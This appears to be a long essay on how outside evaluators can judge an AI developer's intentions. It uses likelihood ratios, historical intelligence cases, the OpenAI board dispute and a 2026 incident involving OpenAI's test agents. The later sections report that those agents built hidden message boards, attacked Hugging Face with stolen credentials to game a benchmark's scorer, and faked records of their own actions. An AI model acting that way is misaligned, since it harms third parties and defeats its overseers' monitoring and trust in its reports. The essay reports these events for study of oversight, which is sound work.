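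How much an evaluator should infer from a refusal depends on how often a sound developer would refuse the same request. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 developers have a serious problem. If 60% of those 20 would refuse to hand over a year of committee messages, and half of the 80 sound developers would also refuse to protect their secrets, then 12 troubled and 40 sound developers refuse. A refusal therefore raises the chance of a serious problem only from 20% to 23%.

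The evaluator can then offer to read the messages at the developer's office, take no copies and let the developer remove technical details first. If only 10% of sound developers would refuse this offer, and the troubled ones refuse as often as before, then 12 troubled and 8 sound developers refuse. A developer that refuses now has a 60% chance of being troubled. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an evaluator should make it as easy as possible to agree before treating a refusal as evidence of a problem.

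An evaluator could therefore adopt rules like these, and publish them before the work begins:

- Draw no inference unless there is evidence that the record exists and that the company has it. A calendar entry for a meeting is some evidence that somebody took notes.
- Offer at least one safer way to see the record, and log the company's answer.
- Compare the refusal with how the company treated similar requests. If it handed over the committee's messages for ten months and withheld those for May, a general policy on confidentiality can't explain the difference.
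- Limit the inference to the question that the record would have answered. A refusal to show the messages about one threshold is not evidence that the company lies about everything.
- Let the company respond before publication, and change the conclusion if it produces the record.

The rule about similar requests can also work in a company's favour. If every developer refuses to show evaluators its legal advice, evaluators can learn very little about any one developer from its refusal.

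Adverse inference could also punish the wrong companies. If a developer receives 200 requests from an evaluator and refuses 15, a public log of refusals will show 15 entries for it and none for a developer that lets nobody in. Readers might then think worse of the more open company, and other companies would learn to keep evaluators out. The log should therefore list granted requests too. Evaluators could also send the same basic requests to every leading developer, including those that have never agreed to an evaluation, and publish which developers did not reply.

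## Weighing the evidence for and against intent

A refusal to hand over records usually changes the probability of intent only a little, as does most other evidence about motive. An evaluator who has a dated draft, two interviews and a refusal still has to judge how strong the evidence is as a whole.

### Combining several pieces of evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. The evaluator starts with the prior odds, the odds that seem reasonable before looking at any evidence, and multiplies them by the ratio for each piece of evidence.

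Suppose that a developer rewords a safety threshold shortly before assessing a model that comes close to it, as Anthropic did in May 2026. The evidence and numbers that follow are invented for illustration and describe no real company. The evaluator begins by thinking that there is a 20% chance of deliberate evasion, which is odds of 1 to 4, and then learns three things:

- The first draft of the new wording dates from after the model's early results. The evaluator thinks this is three times as likely if the company was evading the threshold as if it was not, so the ratio is 3.
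- Nobody had complained about the old wording before those results. The ratio is 2.
- The board papers on the change do not mention the model. The ratio is 1.5.

The new odds in favour of evasion are 1/4 × 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, which is a probability of 2.25/3.25, or about 69%.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the items are independent, meaning that if the evaluator already knew whether the company was evading the threshold, learning one item would not make the others more or less likely. That would be roughly true if the draft came from a document's edit history, the lack of complaints from a search of the message archive and the board papers from the company secretary. But if a policy manager mentioned all three in a single briefing, and she misremembered the order of events or had a grudge against whoever wrote the new wording, all three items would be affected. The evaluator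 might then count the whole briefing as one item with a ratio of 3, which gives odds of 0.75 and a probability of about 43%. Evasion would then be less likely than not, whereas the same three claims from independent sources would make it likely.

Evidence of innocence has a likelihood ratio below 1, and one strong piece of it can outweigh several suspicious records. If the evaluator later found a draft with the same wording, written before anyone had results, and judged this a tenth as likely under evasion as otherwise, the 69% probability of evasion would fall to about 18%.

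The phrase "as otherwise" lumps together the four other explanations for a weakened commitment. The table separates them, starting again from the prior and applying only the silence of the board papers:

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance that the board papers would not mention the model | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate evasion | 20% | 80% | 28% |
| Honest revision | 40% | 30% | 21% |
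| Negligence | 20% | 90% | 31% |
| Ignorance | 10% | 90% | 16% |
| Internal disagreement | 10% | 30% | 5% |

Each figure in the last column is the first number times the second, divided by the total of these products for all five rows. The column adds up to 101% because of rounding. Evasion has become more likely, but negligence is now the leading explanation. An evaluator who compared evasion only with honest revision would have used a ratio of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and ended up too suspicious.

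Evaluators have to estimate these ratios because nobody can look them up. If a second evaluator gave the late draft a ratio of 2 instead of 3, she would get 60% where the first got 69%. Writing the ratios down at least shows them which item they disagree about. It doesn't help if everyone gets the same ratio wrong. The best place to look for shared mistakes is in cases where people judged someone's intentions and the records were opened later.

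### How leaders have read their adversaries

Governments have been judging each other's intentions for centuries, and many of their files are now public. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used those files to compare the evidence that political leaders and their intelligence services relied on. She studied British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and the Carter and Reagan administrations' assessments of the Soviet Union.

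The leaders relied heavily on their existing beliefs and personal impressions. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Hitler in September 1938 and wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Six months later Hitler occupied Prague, despite having promised that he had no further territorial demands. Ronald Reagan also changed his mind about an adversary largely through meetings. In Moscow in May 1988 he said that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era. He was right on the whole, and he said this six months before Mikhail Gorbachev announced a cut of 500,000 Soviet troops.

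Intelligence services paid more attention to military capabilities, which they could count and had experts to count. This made them slower than Reagan to conclude that Soviet aims had changed, because most of the weapons were still there.

Yarhi-Milo's three cases are too few to give a success rate, and she chose them to explain how people form judgements, not to score them. Still, Chamberlain and Reagan each met his counterpart in person and came away reassured, and evidently neither could tell from that feeling whether he was right. This fits the laboratory finding that people detect lies only slightly better than chance.

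The intelligence services' habit may be more relevant to AI evaluators. Organisations such as METR are experts in measuring models, so they may be tempted to infer a developer's intentions from test scores and safeguards, roughly as an intelligence service might infer a state's intentions from the number of tanks it has. A developer with excellent safeguards could still plan to drop them. Yarhi-Milo's American cases also show that people with the same information can disagree persistently. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, saw Soviet involvement in the Horn of Africa as part of a wider expansion, while his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, saw mostly local opportunism.

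### Whether intentions can be known at all

Sebastian Rosato argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2015) and a later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), that great powers can almost never be confident about each other's intentions. Intentions are in the heads of a few people who have good reasons to hide them, so outsiders rarely get first-hand information. Second-hand information, such as a state's arms purchases, ideology or past behaviour, is consistent with both friendly and hostile aims. Future intentions are harder still to judge, because a state's leaders and circumstances will change in ways that even the present leaders can't foresee.

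The main reply is that some actions require too much sacrifice to fake. James Fearon, in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), distinguished two kinds of costly signal. In the first, sinking costs, a government gives up resources at the outset whatever happens later, for example by moving an army to a border. In the second, tying hands, it arranges to suffer a penalty only if it breaks its word, for example by making a public commitment that voters would punish it for abandoning. Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), applied the idea to reassurance. A gesture reassures if the sacrifice is small enough that a trustworthy state will make it and large enough that an untrustworthy one won't. Charles Glaser has made a similar argument about arms, since a state that only wants security can give up weapons mainly useful for attack.

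A developer could back a promise not to release any model that has failed its safety tests by paying a deposit to an insurer, which it would lose if it broke the promise. Suppose a sincere developer thinks there is a 5% chance that it will ever do so, while a developer that expects to drop the promise thinks the chance is 60%. Suppose also that being believed is worth $30 million to either developer.

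- With a deposit of $20 million, the sincere developer expects to lose $1 million and the insincere one $12 million. Both pay, so the deposit tells the insurer nothing.
- With a deposit of $100 million, the expected losses are $5 million and $60 million. Only the sincere developer pays.
- With a deposit of $1 billion, the expected losses are $50 million and $600 million, and neither pays.

The deposit distinguishes the sincere developer from the insincere one if it is between $50 million (30/0.6) and $600 million (30/0.05). Spending $100 million on a safety laboratory is a weaker signal than it looks, because it would cost an insincere company the same amount. The spending distinguishes them only if the sincere company also values the research, which lowers that company's net cost.

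The example assumes the insurer can tell when the developer has broken the promise. If the developer can rewrite its tests, it can keep the deposit and release the model anyway. Rosato would also object that states make sacrifices for several reasons at once. Gorbachev's troop cuts saved money that the Soviet economy badly needed. Rosato argues that American leaders stayed uncertain about Soviet intentions even as the Cold War was ending, while Kydd reads the same events as successful reassurance.

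Glaser and Kydd both answered Rosato in the journal that published his article, and part of the disagreement is about how much confidence anyone needs. Rosato asks whether a state can be close to certain about another state's intentions, which matters if a mistake could mean being conquered. An insurer deciding whether to cover a developer might need to know only whether the chance of a serious problem is above or below 10%, so evidence that would not satisfy Rosato can still be useful to it. An evaluator may also read internal messages, which spies seldom manage to do. Rosato's point about the future is harder to answer, because an evaluator cannot learn from this year's messages who will be running the company in three years.

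### Iraq's missing weapons

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and to let inspectors check. Iraq delayed the inspectors, hid documents, and denied until 1995 that it had ever made biological weapons. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and an American-led coalition invaded the following March.

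The coalition then sent the Iraq Survey Group to find the weapons. Its head, Charles Duelfer, reported in September 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and ended its nuclear programme the same year. The group found no biological weapons.

Many people had treated the obstruction as strong evidence of an arsenal, reasoning that a government with nothing to hide would have cooperated with inspectors to get the sanctions lifted. They were probably right that Iraq would obstruct inspectors if it had weapons, but they underestimated the other half of the likelihood ratio, the chance that it would obstruct them without weapons. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of obstruction was 95% with an arsenal and that an analyst thought it was 20% without one. Starting from even odds, obstruction raises the chance of an arsenal to 83%. But if a disarmed Iraq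 would have obstructed inspectors 80% of the time, the chance rises only to 54%.

There are two main accounts of why a disarmed government behaved this way. Duelfer emphasised Saddam Hussein's fear of Iran, which gave him a reason to leave some doubt about what weapons he had. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used captured Iraqi records and interviews for *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), doubts that the ambiguity was a deliberate strategy. Iraq had destroyed its weapons in secret and without keeping proper records. To disclose this, it had to admit that it had lied, and it then couldn't prove that the weapons were gone. The leadership also disagreed about how much to admit, and officials did not always carry out orders to cooperate.

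Some of what looked like Iraqi concealment was an effort to comply. In February 2003, the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, played the Security Council a recording of an Iraqi officer ordering another to remove the phrase "nerve agents" from radio instructions. Analysts who had watched Iraq cheat for ten years took this as another attempt to cheat. After the invasion, Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray studied Iraqi documents and interviewed former officials. In *Saddam's Delusions* (2006), they wrote that such messages came from an effort to make sure that nothing left over from the old weapons programmes would put Iraq in breach.

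People can also use a witness's evidence selectively, as Western governments did with Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law. After he defected in 1995, Iraq handed over many documents about its weapons programmes, and these governments cited this for years as proof that Iraq revealed things only when caught. They rarely mentioned that Kamel had also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed the weapons.

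Duelfer thought that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, although he found no written plan to do it. So the analysts were badly wrong about the arsenal but less wrong about what Saddam wanted. An evaluator can make the same mistake by finding messages in which a developer's executives wish they could escape a safety rule and concluding that they escaped it.

An AI developer could easily get into Iraq's position on a smaller scale. Suppose its staff once skipped a required test, quietly fixed the problem and deleted the messages about it. When an evaluator later asks about that test, the company can either admit to a breach it can't prove it has fixed or stonewall, just as it would if it were hiding something worse. The evaluator could make admission easier by giving the company a fixed period at the start to correct old statements and agreeing not to treat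 each correction as a new sign of bad faith.

### OpenAI's board crisis and the WilmerHale review

The closest thing AI has to an opened archive concerns the firing of Sam Altman. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed him as chief executive, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It agreed to rehire him four days later. According to OpenAI (2023), the reconstituted board then set up a committee of two directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, which interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale to investigate.

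WilmerHale had more access than almost any AI evaluator. OpenAI says the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board. But OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) reports that OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024.

More of the record came out because Elon Musk sued. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and given it $38 million, alleged that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken a promise to keep it a nonprofit. In July 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the firing, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). In October the trial judge upheld an order for a memo about Brockman that the board had read before firing Altman (MLex, 2025). The case went to trial in spring 2026.

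| Question | WilmerHale's findings, in OpenAI's summary | What came out in the lawsuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why did the board fire Altman? | It had lost trust in him. | Helen Toner, a former director, described a pattern of behaviour related to his honesty and his resistance to oversight. |
| Was safety a reason? | The decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. | At least one of the alleged lies was about whether a model could skip a safety review. |
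| How carefully did the board check? | It acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. | The author of the main memo had not spoken to several of the people named in it. |
| Had Altman lied? | The summary gives no finding, except that his conduct "did not mandate removal". | Former colleagues testified that he had. He said that he was honest. |

The seemingly contradictory answers about safety may be consistent. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her the legal department had cleared a new model to bypass the company's internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth. The directors might have cared about this because they thought Altman had lied, not because they thought the model was dangerous. WilmerHale's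 statement about the board's reasons would then be accurate. But someone who read only the summary would probably not have guessed that the loss of trust was connected to a safety review. WilmerHale may have discussed the episode in its full report, which the public can't read.

The lawsuit also revealed weaknesses in the case against Altman. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director at the time, had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a forum post, reproduces some of his sworn testimony about the memo from 1 October 2025. He said that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. One passage claimed that Altman had been pushed out of an earlier job for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap,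 but he never asked Lightcap about it. The memo also covered the safety review of the GPT-4 Turbo model, and Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said that it had not occurred to him and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

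The directors therefore had something close to the single company briefing in the threshold example. If the memo described ten independent episodes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, together they would multiply the odds that Altman was habitually dishonest by about 58. If all ten depended on Murati's account, they might deserve little more weight than her word. Screenshots are harder to make up than memories, but whoever chooses them can leave out the messages before and after.

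Evaluators can easily count the same episode more than once. Apparently the same safety review appears in Sutskever's memo, in Murati's testimony, and in the opinion of a governance expert whom Musk's lawyers called. The expert's opinion is not evidence for the facts it relies on. The Mendocino Voice (2026) explains that he assumed Musk's lawyers would prove them, including that Altman had released the model without a review and falsely said that none was needed.

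Some of the evidence seems to be independent of Murati. On a 2024 podcast, Toner said the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund. Sutskever also testified about his own dealings with Altman, who he said had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) puts his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, so criticising its chief executive could have cost him a great deal. That makes his testimony somewhat more believable, although he also runs a competing company and had wanted Altman removed for at least a year.

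Musk's lawyers used the accusations to argue that nobody could trust Altman, while OpenAI's lawyer used her questions to show how little the directors had checked. She also asked about Toner's links to people connected with Anthropic, which the board briefly discussed merging with that weekend. Altman called the firing an "incredible betrayal" (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). He also told the court that he disagreed with testimony that depicted him as dishonest (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

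On 18 May 2026 the advisory jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI unanimously found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted the finding. The jurors therefore never decided whether Altman and Brockman had breached their duty to the nonprofit mission, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyer said the verdict confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", and that OpenAI was still driven by its mission (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*).

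Lawyers in *Musk v. Altman* could demand documents and question people under threat of perjury, which no AI evaluator can do. Yet Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no smoking-gun document in the first two weeks of testimony, and the judge remarked that the trial came down to whom the jurors would believe. An evaluator with weaker powers should expect many questions about motive to depend on whom they believe, too.

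WilmerHale's reported findings hold up fairly well in the comparison. Sutskever's deposition supports the finding that the board acted in a hurry and without a full inquiry, and he said under oath that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. But the published findings explain why the old board acted, while a customer or regulator deciding whether to trust OpenAI would mostly want to know whether the board's complaint about Altman was true. It took a hostile lawsuit and more than two years for the public to see much of the evidence on that question.

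### Errors that recur

One mistake in several of these cases is mirror-imaging, or assuming that the other side thinks as you do. In September 1962, when Soviet nuclear missiles were already arriving in Cuba, American intelligence analysts under Sherman Kent judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put them there because that would be reckless. The analysts who expected an innocent Iraq to cooperate made the same kind of mistake. An AI evaluator who worries about catastrophic risk might assume that a manager who approved a risky release shared that worry and suppressed it, when the manager had never believed in the risk. It helps to have someone on the team who has launched commercial products under a deadline and can recognize how such a manager thinks.

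Meeting an executive can influence an evaluator too much. An hour with a frank and likeable chief executive is easier to remember than 200 invoices, and Chamberlain's example suggests how far such a meeting can mislead. Interviews with executives still provide useful evidence, so the evaluator could write down its estimate just before and just after each important one. If the estimate moves from 40% to 20%, the evaluator should be able to name something the executive said that accounts for the change and that somebody can check. If only its opinion of the executive changed, the evaluator should return the estimate to 40%.

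Evaluators may also mistake one person's sincerity for the company's. Gorbachev seems to have meant what he told Reagan, but in August 1991 members of his own government tried to overthrow him. A head of safety may truthfully say that she would never let a dangerous model out, but how much that tells evaluators about the company depends on whether she can stop a release and what happened the last time she tried. Similarly, a cynical email from a sales manager who has no say over releases isn't good evidence that the company is cynical.

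Finally, intentions can change quickly, though people tend to assume they will last. OpenAI's directors intended to replace Altman when they voted on 17 November 2023. Sutskever had considered it for at least a year and had told the other directors that he thought firing Altman was appropriate. Within days he had signed a letter asking for Altman's return, and he later explained that he was trying to save the company from being destroyed. An evaluator who had interviewed the directors on the night of the vote and read all their messages could have described their intentions perfectly, but would still have been wrong about who would be running OpenAI a week later. The directors hadn't expected the firing to destabilise the company, so a better question would have been what they would do if most of the staff threatened to leave.

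## Reporting the finding and its limits

An accurate finding about intent can go out of date within days, as one about OpenAI's directors would have in November 2023. It can still be useful if readers know exactly which question it answers and which events would mean it no longer applies. Readers rarely see the evidence behind such a finding, so they need this information to decide how far to trust the evaluators who have seen it.

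### What the report should contain

A report on a developer's intentions should include at least:

- The question, in the words both sides agreed before the work began, with any later changes and who asked for them. "Had the release committee seen the failed tests when it voted?" is much narrower than "Does the company mean its safety policy?" Readers who see only a reassuring answer may assume it answers the broader question.
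- The access that the developer agreed to and the access it refused, including who picked the records and the interviewees.
- The rival explanations, with the evidence for and against each. Explanations that the evaluator had no way to test belong here too.
- The evaluator's confidence in the finding.
- What would change the finding. If the evaluator writes that a draft from before April would make evasion much less likely, a company that disagrees knows what to produce.
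- How long the finding holds. It might lapse after a year, or sooner if the people who approve releases leave.

Confidence is best given as a number, because people interpret words like "possible" very differently. In 1951, Sherman Kent's intelligence office wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80% (*Words of Estimative Probability*, 1964).

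The evaluator should also describe how strong the evidence for the number is. A 60% chance of evasion based on dated drafts from the company's server is a firmer judgement than a 60% chance based on one interview, because the next document is less likely to change it.

### Wording the evidence can carry

"The company acted in good faith" is a claim about everything the decision-makers were thinking, including whatever they wrote in records that nobody drew. An evaluator will almost never have enough evidence for it. The table gives some more modest alternatives:

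| What the evaluator has | Wording it can carry | Wording it cannot carry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A clean random sample | "The records we drew show no sign of evasion." | "The company acted in good faith." |
| A clean file that the company assembled | "The documents we received are consistent with the company's account." | "The documents confirm the company's account." |
| A written representation | "The company stated that no earlier drafts exist. We did not check this." | "No earlier drafts exist." |
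| Interviews with two of five committee members | "Both members we interviewed gave the same reason." | "The committee's reason was a fear of misuse." |
| A refusal | "The company declined to show us the messages from May, so we cannot say whether anyone discussed the launch." | "We found no evidence that anyone discussed the launch." |

Even a finding of "no sign of evasion" should come with an estimate of how many revealing records the evaluator could have missed. In the earlier example, an evaluator read 40 of a committee's 400 records, chosen at random. If 28 of the 400 had been revealing, the sample would have missed all of them slightly less than 5% of the time. So if the sample is clean, and the evaluator would have recognised a revealing record, the evaluator can be fairly confident that there are fewer than 28, though there could still be two dozen.

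Unfavourable findings need the same care. "The company lied about its filters" is a claim about what somebody knew and wanted. It is easier to defend "The statement was false, and two of the four people who approved it had received an email explaining why", and most readers will find that serious enough.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The outside report on the Hugging Face attack is a good case to try this checklist on. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but they found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software repository. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

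*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research found after six days at OpenAI. They were not trying to judge OpenAI's intentions, but readers could easily take an independent report on the incident as a verdict on the company.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
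2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to their behaviour?

All seven questions are about the agents or the test. OpenAI asked for the last one, and the answer was broadly yes, since ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. The question was sensible, but it directs attention to the benchmark's design. None covers why OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks or who was supposed to be watching them. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes.

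OpenAI also set the date range, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from 7 July or later. It said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the repository that day, and 13 July because the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. Those limits are reasonable for a study of the attack, but a study of the company would also need to cover May, when agents began using unsanctioned message boards, and the week after 13 July, when OpenAI had to work out what had happened and decide what to tell people.

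The investigators read the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They couldn't query the model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said it had also closed that model to its own researchers. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each dataset.

The investigators also had far too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is roughly a short word), so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that sometimes took the investigators a while to catch. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious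 code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

An evaluator of intent will face the same problem with several hundred thousand emails, and a developer's own model might be biased in favor of the developer's executives. The evaluator could use another company's model as a check, and could also add invented incriminating messages to a copy of the archive and report how many the model found. If the model found 12 of 20, readers would know how much weight to give a finding of "no sign of evasion".

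The August report's wording is mostly a good example to follow. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI "attested" that the transcripts were unredacted, and state separately that they themselves noticed no evidence of redaction. They also report that agents faked the record of some of their own actions in "at least" 96 transcripts. They wrote "at least" because they knew their search had missed some cases.

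They also thanked OpenAI's staff for being forthcoming, and that description may well have been accurate in August. Less than two months later, OpenAI dismissed two people who had worked on its investigation, one of them METR's main technical contact. If the report had included a finding that OpenAI's staff could speak freely to outsiders, it would have needed to give a date after which readers should no longer rely on that finding.

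### What the investigation left open about OpenAI

Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's decisions before the attack comes from the company. In the technical report that it published on the same day, OpenAI gives this sequence:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw instances of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the repository as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
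- On 5 July, after the repository had failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline and made fixes over two days.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the tests. The agents set up a new message board the next day.

OpenAI adds that in early July the message board's existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". If that is right, the company's responders knew something on 27 June that their leaders still did not know more than a week later. The leaders could have been ignorant, or negligent if a ticket describing the message board was waiting for them. The research managers who wanted the test results may have known about the message board, since the statement covers only the leaders responsible for incidents. If a manager knew and pressed to restart anyway, that would look more like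 recklessness.

Wijk and colleagues can't help readers choose between these explanations. They mention that OpenAI approved the restart, but they had no remit to ask who approved it or what that person had read. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings, but OpenAI engaged those advisers itself.

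According to one of their footnotes, several OpenAI researchers told them that the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. An evaluator of intent should follow this up by asking when each of those researchers learned this and whom they told.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI says that on 20 July it found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July. On that account, it disclosed its responsibility within about a day, which counts in its favour. An evaluator could test the account by checking whether anyone at OpenAI suspected the agents before 20 July, but the outside investigation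 did not cover events after 13 July.

The report supports detailed findings about the agents but very few about OpenAI. It does show that OpenAI handed over transcripts from the vast majority of the agents that used the main message board between 7 and 13 July. The investigators picked 100 of that week's messages at random and linked 99 of them to agents in their dataset. This is decent evidence that OpenAI did not hide inconvenient agents from that week, but it doesn't help explain why the tests resumed. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, although the agreed period began on 26 June.

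### What a redaction statement can tell readers

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the August report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR and OpenAI tried to agree on how to describe each cut. In a summary at the top of the report, METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted "no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

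Readers can learn something from the summary's ordinary wording, because METR would have had to change it if OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let METR describe it. But as in the Frontier Risk Report, "our conclusions" were about AI agents, not managers' decisions. A report on intent should instead refer to the question, as in "The company removed nothing that bears on why it resumed testing."

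OpenAI's terms for outside reviewers have varied a good deal:

| Work | OpenAI's control over publication | What readers could learn about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's review of safety tests on an open model, October 2025 | Review and approval of the whole post | That OpenAI had to approve it |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | Descriptions of most important cuts, and a summary statement |
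| Trial of OpenAI's monitoring system, published October 2026 | Redaction of sensitive information from a broad summary | That OpenAI could redact, but not what it had redacted |
| Apollo Research's assessment, agreed November 2026 | Requests to redact confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions |

The first row comes from METR (2025), which opens with its note on independence. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, in The Straits Times, reports that OpenAI received 61 pages on the monitoring trial while the public got a summary. METR and Redwood disclosed that they had not verified OpenAI's claim to have fixed the problems. The trial's readers learned less about redactions than the August report's readers did, so the terms did not improve steadily. Companies had "no editorial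 control" over the Frontier Risk Report, according to METR's announcement, which Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces.

Apollo's agreement also restricts what it can publish from conversations with staff, which would matter a great deal for judging intent. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish such information unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

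This can work for a technical claim, such as how often a monitoring system ran. But suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that her manager dismissed a warning because a launch was close. The evaluator can look for a message that proves this. If it finds none, it has to ask the company to attest to something embarrassing, and the request may reveal who talked. Collecting several such points and asking about them together would be safer. The report could then state how many attestations the company declined and on which subjects.

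### The critics and the reply

Critics of the August report mostly blamed OpenAI's terms rather than the investigators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed to the six days on site and the heavy use of AI, and called the result "not exactly a complete study". The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the facts about the time on site and the use of AI come from the August report itself.

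Other critics online were harsher. Some thought nobody in another industry would call an investigation independent if the company could redact the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back. Others objected to using Sol to examine agents it had worked with, because if Sol was colluding with them, it could have covered for them. Wijk and colleagues concede much of this. They noticed no case of Sol lying, but are not confident they would have caught one.

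OpenAI widened the access twice, which is the best reply to the critics. The investigators began the first visit with about 80 transcripts, and when they asked for broader data, OpenAI gave them about 200 more and the full message board. After the second visit, they warned in a draft that their transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated their analysis, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of it, and invited them back to study a much fuller set. They learned only then that agents had succeeded in faking some records of their actions.

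A company that wanted a weak report could have left the investigators with only the partial data. But OpenAI also had a selfish reason to help, since publishing the draft would have shown how little data the investigators had. Evaluators can use this incentive by writing the limitations section early and showing it to the company while there is still time to fix the problems.

However, both extra visits covered the same seven questions. The additional transcripts answer critics who doubted the findings about the agents, but not those who wanted an investigation of OpenAI.

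Publishing a narrow report seems better than publishing nothing, as long as its limits are as prominent as its findings. Some critics thought METR should have withdrawn when it couldn't examine how the agents' coordination began. That would have protected METR's reputation, but the public would have had only the accounts from OpenAI and Hugging Face. People would probably have known less, for instance, about the agents' attempts to tamper with their own records. METR did fairly well at making the report's limits prominent, with the exclusions on the second page and a long section on limitations.

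Wijk and colleagues make their most important admission in a footnote, where they write that METR depends on good relationships with companies and that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims. They also made corrections after feedback from OpenAI, along with edits to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

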